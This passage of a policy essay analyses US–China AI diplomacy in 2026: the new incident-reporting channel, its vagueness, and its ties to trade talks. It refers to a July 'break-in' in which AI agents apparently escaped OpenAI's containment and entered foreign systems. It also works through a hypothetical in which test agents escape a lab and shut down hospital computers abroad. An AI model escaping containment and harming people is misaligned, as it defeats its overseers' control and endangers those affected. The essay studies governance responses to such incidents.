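Diplomacy over AI began before the break-in, when American and Chinese delegations discussed guardrails during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent thought China was interested because the United States was ahead.

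After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI. Karson and Koh report that Bessent expected discussions on the protocol to begin within four to eight weeks. The first session that China's commerce ministry counts as an AI dialogue took place in September, about four months after the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the eighth round of trade talks. At those talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

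Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. It also said they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published almost the same text the next day. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese version called it AI.

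Neither text defined an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing was warmer in public, as *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports.

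The two armed forces were working on a parallel arrangement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), China's defence ministry describes the purpose as avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. These talks concern military crises in general, so they do not provide the missing details of the AI channel.

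Bessent gave the fullest American account of the AI talks in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. He also warned that they should have no illusions about their differences, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called for cooperation and careful handling of disagreements, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026).

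A week later, the channel still had no named staff, no public threshold for sending an alert and no agreed response to one. EconoTimes pointed out that the governments had also not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised session of the AI dialogue. Bessent reported one result on AI, an agreement that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. He did not mention thresholds or staffing for the incident channel. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by 28 November how the military pledge would work.

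In a Caixin article on 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would address the causes of incidents, whereas the channel is only for warning about them. But the failures of June and July occurred during training and testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

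The channel's connection to trade is a weakness. The first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks, and Bessent leads on both. At the September summit the leaders extended their trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months. They are to meet again in Miami in mid-December and discuss the truce's future. If the trade talks collapse, the officials who should be setting up the incident channel will be in dispute with each other.

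### What the break-in added

The plan for a dialogue already existed in May, so the July break-in did not cause it. Concern about advanced AI also predated the break-in. Karson and Koh think the Trump administration changed its approach after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. They also note that Xi had already spoken of technology escaping human control.

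The break-in is more likely to have influenced the incident channel. The channel does not appear among the results of the May summit, whose protocol was meant to stop non-state actors from obtaining or exploiting powerful models. In a September interview, Bessent listed out-of-control agents among the main risks the two countries needed to discuss, and also talked about the Hugging Face break-in and the emergency line. The break-in probably made an accident at a well-known laboratory seem as urgent as misuse by criminals.

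Neither government has publicly said that the break-in led to the channel, so the evidence is only circumstantial. Karson and Koh had recommended something very similar after the May summit, without mentioning the break-in. As with SARS, a crisis seems to have moved an existing idea forward. But the SARS negotiators had detailed wording to work from, while the AI negotiators have so far published only a sentence about the channel.

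### The three claims and the five conditions

Blame and rule-making took place in the same months, so the weak claim holds. California filed its suit three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. But the claim was interesting in the health cases because the governments making the rules were also accusing each other of the failures that prompted them, and the governments making rules in 2026 were not doing this.

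For the same reason, the middle claim has barely been tested. The channel is vague, but no evidence connects its vagueness to blame for the break-in. Trump's wish to protect the American lead and Kratsios's objection to global governance are better explanations. Blaming OpenAI may even have helped by letting the two governments discuss loss of control without either having to defend itself. It may also have made a binding rule seem less necessary, since courts and domestic regulators can correct a fault in one company's management.

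The strong claim fails so far. The break-in exposed weak containment, slow detection and the lack of any duty to warn other governments. The channel addresses only the last of these, without a definition or a deadline. It would also leave out the governments of Australia and Mexico, the countries whose systems American models reportedly entered.

This is a poor result for a first incident, since missing duties should be the easiest fault to fix. The most likely reason is that the harm was too small to pressure governments as Chernobyl and SARS did. It is also early, and the strong claim will have more support if the two countries agree on thresholds in the next few months.

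The table applies the five conditions from the earlier cases to the break-in, and then to a harder case in which one government hides an incident that harms the other's country.

| Condition | Break-in of July 2026 | Hidden incident between the two powers |
|---|---|---|
| A draft ready beforehand | Partly: a planned dialogue and outside proposals | Fails if the channel still has no thresholds |
| A separate forum for inquiry | Yes: METR's investigation | Probably fails, because the evidence would be on the accused country's servers |
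| The accused takes part | The accused is a company, which domestic law can compel | Doubtful |
| The accuser stays in | No government accused another | Doubtful |
| A cost that others must share | Weak: any laboratory could have a similar accident, but the harm was limited | Depends on whether the victim believes it was an accident |

### If one government hid an incident that harmed the other

Suppose AI agents being tested at a laboratory in one of the two countries escape and shut down hospital computers in the other. On the third day, the laboratory recognises the agents as its own and tells its government, which orders it to say nothing. The other government sees an attack from its main rival's territory. A month later, an employee of the laboratory tells a newspaper what happened.

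The first government had more reason to stay silent than a government facing an outbreak. A hidden disease spreads among the country's own people, and WHO can offer help if the government reports it. In this case the patients are foreign and the rival would offer no aid. In the earlier illustration of the reporting decision, a government that was likely to be found out would lose 9 by reporting and 10.2 by staying silent, so it should have reported. Without the aid and the harm at home, it would lose 10 by reporting and only 7.2 by staying silent.

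The danger of mistaken retaliation could reverse this. If a government says nothing, its rival may treat an accident as an act of war. In the same illustration, silence stops being the better choice once this danger adds more than 2.8 to its expected loss. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for an alert and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. The incident channel is therefore most useful to a government that fears retaliation more than embarrassment.

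A hotline helps only if the other side answers. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001. Karson and Koh add that China left the telephone line between the defence ministries unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. China did not formally suspend the line either time, but it cancelled several related military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit, which made the line unusable in practice.

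These cases suggest that a government may not answer a call whether it is the injured party or the suspect. China did not take the call in 1999, after American aircraft had bombed its embassy in Belgrade. It did not answer in 2023 either, when the balloon was Chinese and China was under suspicion. A government warning of escaped agents might therefore get no answer from the country they harmed, and a government asking about a suspicious attack might get none from the country it suspects. However, Karson and Koh chose these examples to illustrate failure and do not count the occasions when the lines worked.

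All four events were also public, so the silence deprived the two countries of an explanation rather than a warning. In the hypothetical case, nobody would make the first call. The injured government would have to ask, and it would have no right to an answer comparable to WHO's right to request verification. A voluntary channel that excludes accusations would be especially awkward for this, because asking about the source of an attack is close to making an accusation.

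An inquiry would then be very hard to arrange. Investigators would need the laboratory's logs and access to its staff, and possibly to the model itself. That access could reveal commercial and military secrets, and the accused government would have at least as much reason to refuse access as China had to withhold data on the origin of COVID-19. OpenAI's break-in was easier to investigate because METR was not working for a foreign power.

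The accused government might still join talks on new rules if the text named nobody, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl in 1986. The injured government is less certain to stay. The United States left WHO after COVID-19, and China cut off military talks useful to both countries after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Because American and Chinese AI talks are tied to trade, either government could also leave the AI or trade talks to punish the other.

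### Whether a crisis would help or harm

Crisis research by Wilkinson and colleagues suggests that a disaster of this kind could produce an agreement, as Chernobyl did. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they exchanged messages. Some institutional groundwork also exists in this case. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an attempt to make stability last longer.

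The opposite view is that a government that believed its rival had hidden an attack on its hospitals would probably tighten chip restrictions and classify more of its own research. The rival would then expect less credit for admitting the next accident. This view draws on how both governments already talk about AI. Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent.

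Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value AI talks with China because they offer insight into its advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that argument too, and it gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even that exchange.

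The two views disagree less than they seem to, because their examples involve different kinds of harm. Chernobyl's first victims were Soviet citizens, and SARS killed people in Guangdong before it reached Hong Kong. Nobody could easily mistake either for an attack. The Cuban missile crisis was a deliberate confrontation, but each side knew what the other had done. A hidden AI incident could hurt only people in a rival country and look exactly like a deliberate attack. The country that caused it would hold most of the evidence that it wasn't one.

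Under those conditions the pessimistic view is more convincing for the first weeks, when the injured government has to decide how to respond. An agreement might still follow, particularly if the escape frightened the country that caused it. It would be more likely if both governments had already used the channel for minor accidents. Prompt reports like the Soviet one about a submarine accident in October 1986 would give each side some experience of the other's honest mistakes before it had to decide whether a much worse event was also a mistake.
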